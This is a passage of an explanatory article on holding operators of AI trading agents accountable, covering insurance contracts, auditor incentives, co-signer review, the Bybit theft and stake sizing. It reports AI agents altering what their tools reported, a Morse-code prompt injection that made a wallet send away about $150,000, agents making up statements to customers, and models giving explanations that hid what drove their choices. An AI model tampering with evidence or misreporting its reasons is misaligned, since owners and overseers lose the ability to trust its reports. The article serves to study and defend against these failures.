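6. If the rule reports a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the bond goes to the operator. The operator also loses if the records are missing or don't match, so a payout doesn't always mean that the agent misbehaved.

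The signed fingerprints matter because agents, as well as operators, may tamper with evidence. Hua and colleagues cite the research organisation METR, which investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face and found that agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. Hua's team tested its own defence on Base with 16 challenges. In two of these, the operator deleted a forbidden action before committing its records to the blockchain, and the challenge succeeded only where the user had kept a signed fingerprint. Filing a challenge cost about half a cent in network fees.

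VAI still requires trust in the verifier and the operator. The contract accepts the verdict of a single verifier, an ordinary program that a neutral party is supposed to run. A mathematical proof could eventually replace the verifier, but the current version does not include one. VAI also assumes that the operator installs the recording software faithfully. If the operator acts through some other route, the software does not record it. This is a smaller problem for trades than for most tasks, because the ledger records trades anyway.

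A fixed payout also has little relation to the loss. Hua and colleagues say their payment rule could have identified the Lobstar Wilde transfer and an incident in which an attacker used an instruction hidden in Morse code to make an AI-controlled wallet send away about $150,000 in tokens. A claim would have paid the wallet's owner only the agreed sum, perhaps 0.1 ether. A vault with the same cap would have stopped the transfer. VAI therefore makes more sense for promises that a vault can't enforce in advance.

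### How many violations VAI found

Hua and colleagues tested VAI on three existing benchmarks. AgentDojo gives agents tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel while attackers plant instructions. In τ³-bench, agents serve customers of an airline and a shop under written policies. ClawsBench tests agents on office tasks in simulated workplace services. The agents in the first two used GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both small models with public weights. The ClawsBench agent was OpenClaw running GLM-5.2. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, the researchers also improved the agents' records, for instance by adding a tool that let the user approve an exact action.

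| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Detected with original records | Detected with better records | False alarms in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | Not changed | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51, then 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7%, then 7.4% |

The overall rates depend heavily on where the violations come from. AgentDojo supplies 60% of them, and its attackers pursue concrete goals, such as a transfer to a particular account, that a list of approved recipients catches well. The customer-service tasks are more like the relationship between an owner and an operator, because the agent has to get consent, check conditions and tell the truth. With the original records, VAI missed more than four-fifths of the violations in these tasks.

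Better records helped mainly by showing whether the customer had consented. Among the τ³-bench runs in which VAI still missed a violation, 81 required knowing whether the agent had made up something it told the customer, and 17 required judging whether a request was within the agent's powers. A trading agent that gives its owner a false reason for a purchase would probably go undetected for the same reason.

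Most of the false alarms had a similar cause. In one run, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. VAI reported a violation because the address wasn't in the structured list of recipients. Other cases depended on how a rule was interpreted. A ClawsBench policy required agents to change strategy after more than three identical requests, to prevent loops, and VAI flagged an agent that had reread a document several times while editing it. The language models used to label the runs had marked no violation, but the human reviewers judged that there was one.

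Those labels are uncertain. Three language models voted on the label for each τ³-bench and ClawsBench run, and two people checked a sample of 30 runs from each benchmark. The people's labels matched the models' on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. In the ClawsBench sample, the people found five violations, only one of which the models had flagged.

None of the three benchmarks tests trading. AgentDojo's banking tasks involve payments, but no agent has to decide whether a token is worth its price. About 70% of all runs included a violation, far more than a usable trading agent would produce. Suppose an agent broke its operator's promises in 5 of every 100 months of trading. At the rates measured with the original records, VAI would detect about three of the bad months and raise false alarms in about six of the good ones. About two-thirds of the payouts would go to owners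 whose agents had done nothing wrong. The false-alarm rate should be much lower for a narrow promise such as "never pay an unlisted address", if the list is complete.

### Paying for repair

Recourse, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, requires the operator to specify more in advance. For each type of action, the contract must list the resources the agent may touch, a way to repair damage, the losses covered, a payout formula and the accepted evidence. If the repair is not enough, software uses these terms to decide whether the claim qualifies for automatic payment, goes to an arbitrator or falls outside the agreement.

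Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately introduced ten kinds of failure, and the software sent every one to the expected destination. They had written both the routing software and the list of expected destinations, so the result mainly shows that the program follows its specification. When they tried the system on local copies of a database, a code repository and a cloud service, every receipt came from software under the operator's control. Under the system's grading of evidence, any claim in those tests would have had to go to an arbitrator.

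For a vault, VAI's fixed payout is easier to apply than repair because no one has to measure how much of a trading loss was the agent's fault. The drawback is that an owner who lost $50 would receive the same $500 as one who lost $5,000.

Both systems also depend on someone watching for problems. In the Recourse simulations, uncompensated harm rose to about five times its normal level when no one challenged false claims. When half of the challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of the claims it decided.

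### Evidence from outside the blockchain

A stronger rule doesn't help if the contract lacks the facts to apply it, which researchers call the oracle problem. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) points out that a ledger can prove someone made a statement, so they can't later deny it, but the statement may still be false. In supply chains, the paper's subject, a carrier may record that a shipment stayed cold when it didn't. An operator may likewise falsely record that its agent used a certain prompt.

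Tools such as DECO and Town Crier can prove that a particular website sent particular data, so an owner could show that an exchange was quoting $1.00 when the agent paid $1.20. VAI's fingerprints can show that nobody has edited a record since the software created it. Neither method can show that the price was fair or that the original record was complete.

DX Terminal Pro kept unusually complete records, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, the result of the checks and the outcome of each trade. Barton and colleagues could therefore tell what a list of missed trades would not show, which is whether the model was confused, the instruction was contradictory or the order was correctly rejected. But they were examining their own system, whereas in a dispute the operator would be supplying the evidence against itself.

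An agent's explanation of its motives is even weaker evidence. In a related test, the DX developers kept the market data from real trading situations but swapped the token names, using 383 names in 18,560 calls to models. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited only market data. A judge who read those explanations would have believed that the agents were acting on the market data. This makes recklessness particularly hard to prove, since proof usually depends on what the agent knew and why it acted.

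### Voters, staked auditors and arbitrators

If a program can't decide a dispute, one option is to let the holders of a token vote on it. Anyone can take part and no company controls the vote, but voting power depends on wealth, and voters need not know anything about trading. In some voting systems, an attacker can also briefly borrow a large block of votes using a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention this danger for systems like Augur, and argue that the fixed bonds in their own design avoid it.

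Staked auditors are meant to be better qualified. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a network that splits an AI system's reasoning into pieces and has each piece checked. Programs check arithmetic and formats, language models check ordinary reasoning, and human experts check the hard cases, at an estimated $1 to $10 per check. The auditors deposit tokens, and those with larger deposits are more likely to be selected and have more weight in the vote. A piece passes if auditors with about two-thirds of the weight approve it.

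The human panels look less reliable than Huang and colleagues suggest. In their example, five experts review a piece and four must vote correctly. One in ten experts is malicious and always votes wrongly, and the others make mistakes 30% of the time. Huang and colleagues put the chance of a correct result at 84.7%. But each seat then votes correctly with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and the chance that at least four of five do so is

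5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 39%

Their general formula gives the same result. With a simple majority, the figure would be about 73%. If an operator needed such a panel's approval to keep its stake, an innocent one would lose its stake more often than not.

These calculations also assume that the auditors make mistakes independently. That is doubtful for language models, as the rush into FEET suggests. Huang and colleagues recommend using models from different families, which should help if those families make different mistakes.

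Their privacy rules are also a problem for trading disputes. Each auditor sees only one piece of the record and its immediate context, so that nobody can copy the whole system. This works for a long calculation, where each step is right or wrong on its own. But in the operator's price-pushing scheme, five ordinary purchases became suspicious only when seen alongside the operator's own trades.

An arbitrator can look at the whole case. Recourse sends disputes through a standard interface that works with Kleros, a service that selects jurors partly by how much they have staked. The person who requests arbitration pays the fee, and the losing side reimburses the winner, which discourages frivolous challenges. Bindschaedler and colleagues took this protection from Kleros and did not test it. They used a stand-in arbitrator because Kleros did not operate on their test network.

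Network fees are unlikely to be the obstacle. At the gas price Hua and colleagues paid on Base, a disputed claim would cost about four cents. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $309, which would consume most of a $493 loss, but they assume a gas price thousands of times higher. The larger expense is paying someone competent to read several weeks of trades, which an expert probably wouldn't do for $10.

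### Paying judges to agree

A network of auditors has to decide which auditors to reward, often without knowing the right answer. *TRUST* therefore counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus. An auditor who agrees earns 6 units. One who disagrees may lose 8, and the loss is more likely if the auditor's reputation is low. Each disagreement also lowers that reputation.

Suppose an auditor with a perfect reputation examines a trade and concludes that the operator cheated. The evidence is subtle, however, and the auditor expects that the panel will clear the operator with a probability of 80%. With the 35% chance of slashing that Huang and colleagues settle on for auditors of this standing, the expected earnings are:

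- voting that the operator cheated: 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.35 × 8 = −1.04
- voting to clear the operator: 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.35 × 8 = +4.24

The calculation does not include the auditor's confidence in its own conclusion. Even if the auditor were certain of the fraud, it would earn more by voting to clear the operator. The other auditors face the same choice, so a whole panel could clear an operator that most of its members think is guilty.

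Huang and colleagues try to prevent copying with sealed votes. Each auditor submits a scrambled version of its vote and reveals the vote only after the deadline, so the auditors can't see each other's votes beforehand. But an auditor can still guess them. Sealed voting works well when the correct answer is also the most predictable one, as when auditors check a sum or look for a payment to a forbidden address. It is least dependable in unusual cases that a careful reviewer would decide differently from a hasty one, which is where the owner most needs human judgement.

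A better test is to mix in cases with known answers and reward auditors for getting those right. *TRUST* proposes this for a data-labelling market. The same method could train and test reviewers of trading disputes on past frauds that courts have examined, though there would be no known answers for new kinds of fraud.

### Refusing to slash when blame is unclear

Cochinescu's protocol takes the opposite approach and penalises only misconduct that signed statements can prove by themselves. Participants in a supply chain publish signed claims about goods. If a company signs one claim that a shipment came from Europe and another that the same shipment came from North America, at least one must be false. The contract can then slash the company's deposit without establishing where the goods came from. This is the same kind of evidence as a validator's signatures on two conflicting blocks.

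If two different companies sign conflicting claims, at least one of them is wrong, but the signatures don't show which. The protocol preserves the contradiction as evidence for people to examine and slashes neither company's stake. In a test on a single machine, the system made no false accusations, but it has not yet been tested with real companies that have reasons to evade it.

An operator could give its clients the same kind of signed statements. If it told one owner that the agent had used a certain model throughout March and told another that the same agent had used a different one, the two statements together would justify an automatic penalty. The statements should be public so that someone can compare them. If the operator's price record conflicted with an oracle's, the contract should not take any of the stake until someone had investigated, because the oracle might be wrong.

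This restraint protects honest operators but misses careful liars. An operator that trades against its clients from a secret wallet and signs the same false denial every month never contradicts itself. Cochinescu acknowledges that his protocol cannot detect such an operator.

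## Do co-signers catch what the agent gets wrong?

An owner who can't count on proving misconduct afterwards may want people to review trades beforehand. In the example vault, any trade above $2,000 needs signatures from two of three people. This means one stolen key isn't enough to approve such a trade, and the co-signers are also supposed to stop trades a sensible person would refuse.

The protection against theft holds no matter how careless the other co-signers are. How useful their signatures are as a review depends on what the co-signers see, how much they understand and whether they bother to look. In Porechna's custody design, the contract can verify who approved an operation and whether enough people did. Each member is also supposed to check the operation against a policy before signing, but a valid signature doesn't show how carefully anyone did this.

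### When the agent holds a key

Suppose each human wrongly approves a bad trade 30% of the time, independently of the others. (The 30% is only an illustration.) If three humans hold the keys of a 2-of-3 vault, the formula used earlier for stolen keys gives the share of bad trades that pass:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

One person reviewing alone would let 30% through, so the other two help only modestly.

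An owner might instead give the agent one of the three keys, so that only one human has to be awake for a trade. The agent always signs its own trades, so a bad trade now passes if either human wrongly approves it. This lets through 1 − 0.7² = 51% of bad trades, compared with 30% when there is a single human whose approval is compulsory. Requiring both humans as well as the agent lets through only 0.3² = 9%, but it also blocks more good trades. The last column of the table assumes that each human refuses or misses 10% of good trades.

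| Who must sign | Bad trades that pass | Good trades that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 30% | 10% |
| Any two of three humans | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any two of the agent and two humans | 51% | 1% |
| The agent and both humans | 9% | 19% |

A "2-of-3" vault can therefore stop almost four-fifths of bad trades or less than half of them. The agent's signature adds no review. It helps against theft only if the contract requires all three signatures, because a thief with both human keys then also needs the agent's.

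A contract can treat some signatures differently from others. Ackee, a firm that audits smart contracts, describes a safeguard in the Mixin protocol that checks the signatures for one particular signer and then allows the transaction only after a delay. An owner could similarly require approval from specific humans.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

Two co-signers who read the same dashboard will often be wrong together. Suppose that for half of the bad trades they rely on the same information and reach the same verdict, which is wrong 30% of the time, while for the other half they judge independently. With both humans required, the share of bad trades that pass is

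½ × 30% + ½ × 9% = 19.5%

That is more than double the 9% for independent reviewers. If both reviewers always have the same information and reach the same verdict, the figure is 30%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed.

An owner can probably gain more by giving the two existing reviewers different information than by adding a third. One could check the token's price on another exchange while the other looks at who has been buying it. Neither should rely on the agent's summary. In the DX developers' test with swapped token names, the models cited market data to explain choices that the names had influenced. Two reviewers who read such an explanation could easily repeat the agent's mistake.

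The worst case is a screen that shows a harmful transaction as a routine one, because nearly all the reviewers may then approve it, even if each is normally careful.

### The Bybit theft

This happened at Bybit, a crypto exchange based in Dubai, on 21 February 2025, in what was then the largest crypto theft on record. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

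Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet made by Safe. The transaction used in the theft had valid signatures from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The attackers didn't have to steal any keys, although requiring three signatures does make key theft much harder. A thief with a 5% chance of stealing each key would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting at least three of the six.

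*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet's contract. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page that the signers used.

It is less certain what the signers saw on the hardware devices that held their keys. Rivas and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group infer that the web page showed the intended transfer. Some devices would have displayed the fields of the real request, but with its crucial instruction in machine-readable code. Bybit had also legitimately approved a similar-looking request in January. Andrew Fierman of the analytics firm Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers did not verify the full details on the device.

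The contract worked as designed. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in it. Bybit's automated system for spotting suspicious withdrawals didn't prevent the theft either. Oded Vanunu of the security firm Check Point told Communications of the ACM that transactions may look normal to such systems when an attacker has gained access by deception. Check Point Research concluded that multi-signature wallets do not guarantee security if an attacker can compromise the signers.

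### What changed after the theft

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's service now rejects a proposal if the signature doesn't match the transaction.

Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) lists nine security audits within a month and more than 50 new measures. Security experts now supervise the whole approval process, which addresses the failure in February. The company also expanded its use of multi-party computation, the technique behind split-key wallets. This makes keys harder to steal, but signers whose screens show false information can approve the wrong transaction just as easily as before.

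Wallet developers have tried to make transactions easier to read. In August 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) proposed a minimum security standard for wallets, whose requirements would include transparent transactions and interfaces that resist compromise. On 12 May 2026 a group of wallet developers and security firms, working with the foundation, launched a standard to end "blind signing", the approval of data that the signer can't interpret. As Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, describes it, the system works in four steps:

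1. Someone, usually the application's developer, writes a description of what the application's transactions do, in a shared format called ERC-7730.
2. A public registry stores and distributes the description.
3. Independent reviewers check it and vouch for its accuracy.
4. The wallet decides which reviewers to trust and shows the signer a readable version of the transaction.

Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, introduced an early version in 2023, well before the Bybit theft. It says its devices verify the description themselves, which should make it much harder for a compromised web page to mislead the signer.

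The research firm Four Pillars points out that coverage is voluntary and that the standard doesn't guarantee safety. A co-signer who reads "swap 20,000 USDC for at least 19,800 tokens" knows what the transaction will do, but not whether the token is worth buying.

Rivas and colleagues also recommend simpler contracts. Bybit's wallet could run instructions from any other contract, although Bybit mostly needed it for transfers. If the wallet could only have made transfers, its transactions would have been easier to display and attackers would have had fewer functions to exploit. The example vault has this advantage because its agent can request only swaps of listed tokens.

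### Signatures that permit more than the screen displays

A wallet's screen can be misleading even when it is accurate. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most 25 USDC by Friday. The wallet displays the right shop, amount, token and date, then signs.

However, it has signed a permit, which lets the shop's account withdraw up to 25 USDC from the buyer's account. Friday is only the deadline for activating the permit. Once active, the permission has no expiry date, and the shop's account can send the money to any address. If someone steals the shop's key a month later, the thief can take any of the 25 USDC that the shop hasn't yet collected.

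Researchers at the University of Notre Dame generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds and ran almost 63,000 attack programs against them on local copies of blockchain software. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program made a transfer that the buyer had not authorised. Of these, 265 had passed two checks, one of the displayed fields and expiry date and one against a list of approved addresses.

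In 90 of the 265, as with the coffee permit, every displayed detail was correct. The others became valid too early, slightly exceeded a limit, or consisted of two signatures for the same payment. Simulating the intended transaction before signing did worse, passing 840 of the 1,680. A simulation shows what should happen next but can miss things the signature will allow later.

You and colleagues propose judging a signature by everything that anyone who holds it could do. On the chosen blockchain and with the chosen token, it should meet three conditions:

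- Every possible recipient is on the approved list.
- All possible transfers together stay within the approved total.
- Every transfer has to execute within the approved period.

They built a checker called Closure, which works out these limits from the signed data and the code of the contracts that will use that data. It rejected all 1,680 faulty objects and accepted the other 450. The median check took at most 12 microseconds for every kind of object, so it would hardly delay a trade.

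The same team wrote the checker and the attacks, so a blind spot could have affected both. As a partial safeguard, they ran a tool that composes its own sequences of actions. It found violations in 49 of the 56 faulty objects in its sample and none in those that Closure had accepted. Because the researchers generated the objects, the results don't show how often real wallets sign faulty ones.

The example vault already meets the condition on recipients, because its contract bans withdrawals and requires purchased tokens to go to the vault. If two co-signers approve a large trade, such as a $20,000 purchase, their signatures should expire within minutes so that nobody can execute it after the market has changed. When a screen offers "up to $10,000 a day" for 30 days, approving it permits up to $300,000 in trades.

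Stricter signatures can be harder for people to review. A companion paper, *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), examined 26,653 USDC payment authorisations on Base and found that 98.7% had followed a path that lets anyone holding the signature submit it. The token contract still limits the risk by fixing the recipient, the amount and the time window, but it often doesn't fix which order the payment is for.

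Allowing only one payment processor to submit a signed payment can require an extra contract that receives the money and forwards it to the merchant. This limits how the signature can be used, but a wallet that displays the signed fields will then show the contract as the recipient instead of the merchant. The signer can't tell from those fields who will be paid, so the wallet also has to display the original order.

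### Delay and workload

Vaults in DX Terminal Pro averaged at most about four trades a day, even counting all of the roughly 300,000 blockchain actions as trades. Two people could reasonably review that many, but activity varied widely between agents. Those on the most active setting traded in 16.8% of their turns, and at that rate an agent taking 290 turns a day would make about 49 trades.

Trades also come in bursts. In the event's largest selling cascade, the median gap between sales was 9.5 seconds. At that pace, about 30 other agents would sell while a co-signer spent five minutes on one request. In the earlier pool of $200,000 and 200,000 tokens, 30 sales of 500 tokens each would push the price down by about 13%. The sale the co-signer had approved would then fail its 1% slippage check, and the agent would have to request approval again at a lower price.

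Delaying most purchases does much less harm. The owner may miss a bargain, but the money stays in stablecoins, and a pause might have kept some vaults out of the rush into FEET. Requiring approval therefore makes sense for large purchases but not for sales into stablecoins.

The cost of reviewing a trade doesn't depend much on its size, while the benefit does. Suppose one trade in 50 is bad and loses 20% of the amount, and two independent reviewers stop 91% of the bad ones. Their review saves on average

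0.02 × 0.20 × 0.91 = 0.364% of the amount traded

The benefit of co-signer approval comes to $1.82 on a $500 trade and $72.80 on a $20,000 trade. If the reviewers' time and the delay together cost $10, approval is worthwhile for trades above about $2,750. The threshold would be higher if the calculation included good trades that the reviewers wrongly refuse.

Reviewers may also become less careful as the number of requests grows, a problem known as approval fatigue. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how a crypto co-signer's error rate changes with workload. The Bybit signers' failure to check their devices is consistent with approval fatigue, but one incident can't show whether routine, time pressure or unreadable data was the cause.

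Even without a measurement, it is possible to work out how bad fatigue would have to be before reviewing fewer trades became safer. Suppose large trades account for 80% of the losses from bad trades, and two reviewers who see only those trades each miss 30% of the bad ones. The owner then suffers 9% of the losses on large trades and all of the losses on small ones:

0.8 × 9% + 20% = 27.2%

If the same people review every trade and fatigue raises their individual error rate to 60%, they let through 0.6² = 36% of all losses, which is worse than if they reviewed only the large trades. If the rate rises only to 40%, they let through 16%, and reviewing everything is clearly better. The two policies perform equally well at an error rate of about 52%.

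### What should people approve?

An owner can ask people to approve each trade, only large trades or only the strategy, or can leave the approval to a program.

| What people approve | Their workload | Speed in a crash | Bad trades that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trade | About four a day on average, but perhaps 49 for a very active agent | Slow | Those that the reviewers miss |
| Trades above a threshold | Only the large trades | Slow for large sales, unless they are exempt | Small ones, and large ones that the reviewers miss |
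| The strategy only | A decision whenever the strategy changes | Fast | Those that misapply the strategy |
| No trades, because a program co-signs | None, apart from setting up the program | Fast | Those that the program cannot recognise |

Co-signers have time to think when they approve a strategy, because changes to it can usually wait. Their approval works best when the strategy is specific. They can judge a rule like "sell half of any token that falls 20% below its purchase price", but if they approve "buy promising tokens", they are approving almost any trade the agent might make.

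An automated co-signer is a program that holds its own key and signs only if a request passes its checks. Rivas and colleagues think an internal service checking transactions against preset policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. The service would have had to read the actual transaction rather than rely on the web page the human signers used. Closure could do a similar job for payments. Fatigue doesn't affect these programs, but they can only apply the rules they have.

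A language model acting as a co-signer could look for problems that no rule covers, such as an odd series of purchases. But it shouldn't be a copy of the agent. The agent proposes only trades it already rates as good, so a copy with the same information will probably approve nearly all of them. Suppose the copy approves 95% of the bad trades it reviews, and a human who approves 30% of bad trades must also sign. If their errors are independent, 28.5% of the bad trades pass, which is hardly better than with the human alone. If a different model approved 40% and its errors were independent of the human's, 12% would pass. Using another company's model and separate data should help, though the two models may still share some mistakes.

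The program's signature should be an extra requirement, not a substitute for a human's. If the agent, the program and one human each hold a key in an ordinary 2-of-3 vault, the agent and the program can approve any trade without the human. The owner can avoid this by having the contract require the program's signature on every trade, plus the humans' signatures on large purchases.

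## How large must a stake be, and whom does it deter?

Co-signers who review only large trades leave the small ones to the agent, and a dishonest operator can take money through those. A stake should make this unprofitable. Suppose that cheating gains the operator an amount G. With probability p, someone proves it, and the operator then loses its stake S and future earnings L. If it keeps the gain either way, cheating doesn't pay when

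G ≤ p × (S + L)

The smallest stake that deters cheating is therefore G ÷ p − L. If cheating gains $1,000 and the victim can prove it half the time, an operator with no future earnings at risk must stake $2,000.

This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders compare the gain from a crime with the likelihood and size of the punishment. In his framework, a larger fine can make up for a lower chance of detection. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, credit him with bringing mathematical economics to the study of penalties.

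That works only if the offender can pay. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause take too little care, because they can't lose more than they have. An anonymous operator is an extreme case because the contract can take only the operator's deposit, and as Alston and colleagues note, a stake cannot fall below zero.

In the formula, S is what one proven violation costs the operator, which may be much less than the amount it has locked up. If a $20,000 reserve pays a fixed $500 per claim and p is 63.6%, the penalty deters only gains of up to $318.

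### A stake for the $100,000 vault

The 63.6% figure is only illustrative here, because it comes from tests unrelated to trading, in which verifiable agent insurance detected that share of the runs with violations. Suppose also that the operator has no future earnings to lose. If it held an ordinary private key and could take the whole $100,000, the stake needed to deter it would be $100,000 ÷ 0.636, or about $157,000, and few operators would lock up more money than they manage.

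The vault's limits make a much smaller stake sufficient. They cap the loss from slippage at $100 a day, so an operator that cheats for 30 days before anyone discovers it gains at most $3,000. A stake of about $4,700 is then enough to deter the operator.

The table shows how the stake changes if the operator has other ways to take money. The last column assumes the owner notices only half of the violations the system could prove.

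| How the operator cheats for 30 days | Gain | Stake if p is 63.6% | Stake if p is 31.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippage of 1% on $10,000 a day | $3,000 | $4,700 | $9,400 |
| The same, plus trading fees of 2.3% that go to the operator | $9,900 | $15,600 | $31,100 |
| The earlier price-pushing scheme, repeated daily for $493 | $14,790 | $23,300 | $46,500 |
| Shifting the reference price by 20% | $60,000 | $94,300 | $188,700 |

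Contract limits therefore make stakes affordable only if the vault has a reference price that the operator cannot influence. The last two schemes both depend on a bad reference price, and even the $20,000 stake in the earlier example would be too small to deter the price-pushing scheme.

Faster discovery proportionally reduces the stake required. If the owner checked the vault every week, an operator could gain only $700 from slippage before discovery, and a stake of about $1,100 would be enough. Paying someone to watch the vault may well be cheaper than asking the operator for more capital.

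The stake also has to grow with the number of vaults. An operator with 20 vaults can cheat all the owners in the same month, so it must stake about $94,000 in total. If it posts one $4,700 stake for all 20 vaults, it can gain $60,000 by cheating and lose only the $4,700.

### Reputation can restrain or tempt

Future earnings can replace some of the stake. Take the operator from the earlier example, which earns $1,000 a year from each of 20 vaults. If someone exposed its cheating, it would lose half of its clients for a year, so L is $10,000. At a p of 63.6%, the expected loss is $6,360, which is more than the $3,000 it could gain from one vault, so it needs no stake to stay honest with that vault's owner. But having more clients also increases what it could gain by cheating, to $60,000 if it cheated all 20 owners at once.

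Gatta and colleagues model this conflict by comparing the gain from a single betrayal with all the fees the operator would otherwise earn, discounting money received later.

With their baseline values, a cheat takes 70% of the money entrusted to it, while an honest operator earns 6% per period. Take $100,000 as the most business that an operator can attract. Returning after a betrayal then costs $5,000, and a newcomer attracts only $1,000 of business. Suppose also that a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, as in several of their experiments, and that reputations barely change from one period to the next. The largest operator's choices are worth

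- staying honest: $6,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $60,000
- cheating once: $70,000 − $5,000 + $540 = $65,540

The $540 is the present value of the fees the operator will earn as a newcomer. The largest operator cheats, but one with $40,000 of business stays honest because it makes $24,000 from honesty and $23,540 from cheating. Operators gain more from cheating once they have more than about $44,600 of business. In this case, an owner who picks the operator with the best reputation would be choosing one that has a reason to cheat.

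The result reverses when operators are more patient. If a dollar next period is worth 95 cents to them instead of 90, the largest operator's honest fees are worth $120,000 and it has no reason to cheat. Without a stake, and with slowly changing reputations, temptation grows with reputation when the share a cheat can take exceeds the value of all future fees per dollar of business. A cheat can take 70%, while the fees are worth 60% at 90 cents and 120% at 95 cents.

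A fairly small stake can also deter cheating. If locking up money costs the operator 3% per period, a stake of about 8% of the business keeps even the largest operator honest in the 90-cent case. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically with very slow reputation changes, they likewise found that raising the stake eventually removed every case in which cheating was profitable.

The 8% is too optimistic for a real market. The calculation assumes that a cheat that starts again stays small almost forever, but it might rebuild its business within a year. The calculation also assumes that the contract always slashes a cheat, so p is 100%.

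The result also depends on the cost of a new identity. If a new identity were free instead of costing $5,000, operators of every size in this example would cheat. Keeping the largest operator honest would require a stake of about 21% of its business. A newcomer would have to stake about 66%, because it has almost no reputation to lose and can cheat and return under a new identity every period.

An operator that plans to leave the market is as hard to deter as that newcomer. It has no future fees to lose and would not have to pay to return, so it needs a stake of about 66%, or $66,000 on $100,000 of business. If the victims could prove the theft only 63.6% of the time, the operator would need a stake of about $106,000.

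Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a cheat to start again under a new name generally deters cheating better than letting it continue under the old one. A cheat that keeps its name gets a lower rating but also keeps the long record that helps attract clients. A reputation system should therefore make a proven betrayal cancel the value of the earlier record, so that hundreds of good ratings cannot offset the betrayal.

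### What a stake does to honest work

An honest operator bears the cost of locking up a stake in every period, while a cheat loses the stake once. Suppose that locking up a dollar costs 7.5 cents per period and that the operator values a dollar next period at 95 cents today. Keeping the dollar locked up forever then costs 7.5 cents ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $1.50 in today's money, which is more than the dollar a cheat loses. In such cases, raising the stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to a large operator.

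This doesn't necessarily turn an honest operator into a cheat. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case where reputations never change, a higher stake never creates new situations in which cheating is profitable, as long as honest work still earns more than the stake costs. They leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fees. An operator in that position would probably leave the market or look for another source of income.

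In the paper's model, a higher stake also never increases an honest operator's effort, and may reduce it. Effort improves the operator's rating and attracts more business, but more business requires a larger stake, so the extra clients are worth less to the operator. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents betrayal.

Hu and Rong expected the opposite, that penalties would encourage safer prompts and more checking. Both views can be right, depending on which offences are penalised. The model slashes the stake only for deliberate betrayal, which an operator can avoid without taking extra care. If the contract also slashes the stake for accidents, taking care saves the operator money.

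The saving may still be too small to matter. Suppose $500 of extra testing each year cuts the chance of a slashable mistake in a vault from 10% to 4%. With a stake of $4,700 and a p of 63.6%, the testing saves the operator about $179 a year in expected penalties, so it isn't worth doing for one vault. But the same testing protects every vault that runs the software. With 20 vaults and a separate stake for each, it saves almost $3,600 a year, so a sensible operator would do it.

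### The operator pays, but the model trades

The operator pays the penalty for a trade the model chose. The stake can't affect that choice unless someone tells the model about it, and even then the model may give it no weight. A penalty also can't deter a mistake the model doesn't recognise, such as Lobstar Wilde's transfer of tokens it had forgotten it owned.

Supporters of stakes reply that an operator losing money through its agent's mistakes can switch models, rewrite the prompt or add software that blocks such mistakes. Alston and colleagues expect that people will need rewards and penalties to align agents that make risky decisions for them. They also point out that it is often hard to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or used its discretion properly.

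This reply is convincing for faults that an operator can find by testing. The DX Terminal Pro developers removed most invented rules by changing the prompt, and a stake gives operators a reason to do such work. The reply is less convincing when a company changes the model behind its service overnight. The operator pays the penalty and may recover little of it, since Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. An operator that paid $100 a month for a model could usually recover no more than $1,200.

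Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models themselves respond to penalties. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which offers the best evidence that they can, gave models a choice between two options, LOCAL and QUERY, and varied the payoffs across 67 combinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from LOCAL to QUERY at the point where the payoffs began to favour QUERY. A model that can do this could also weigh a penalty, if the prompt stated the penalty's size and likelihood as clearly.

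Models responded differently when the penalty came from other players. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. When people can pay to punish those who give little, they contribute about twelve tokens more in the final round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain among language models of any size it tested, and their final contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

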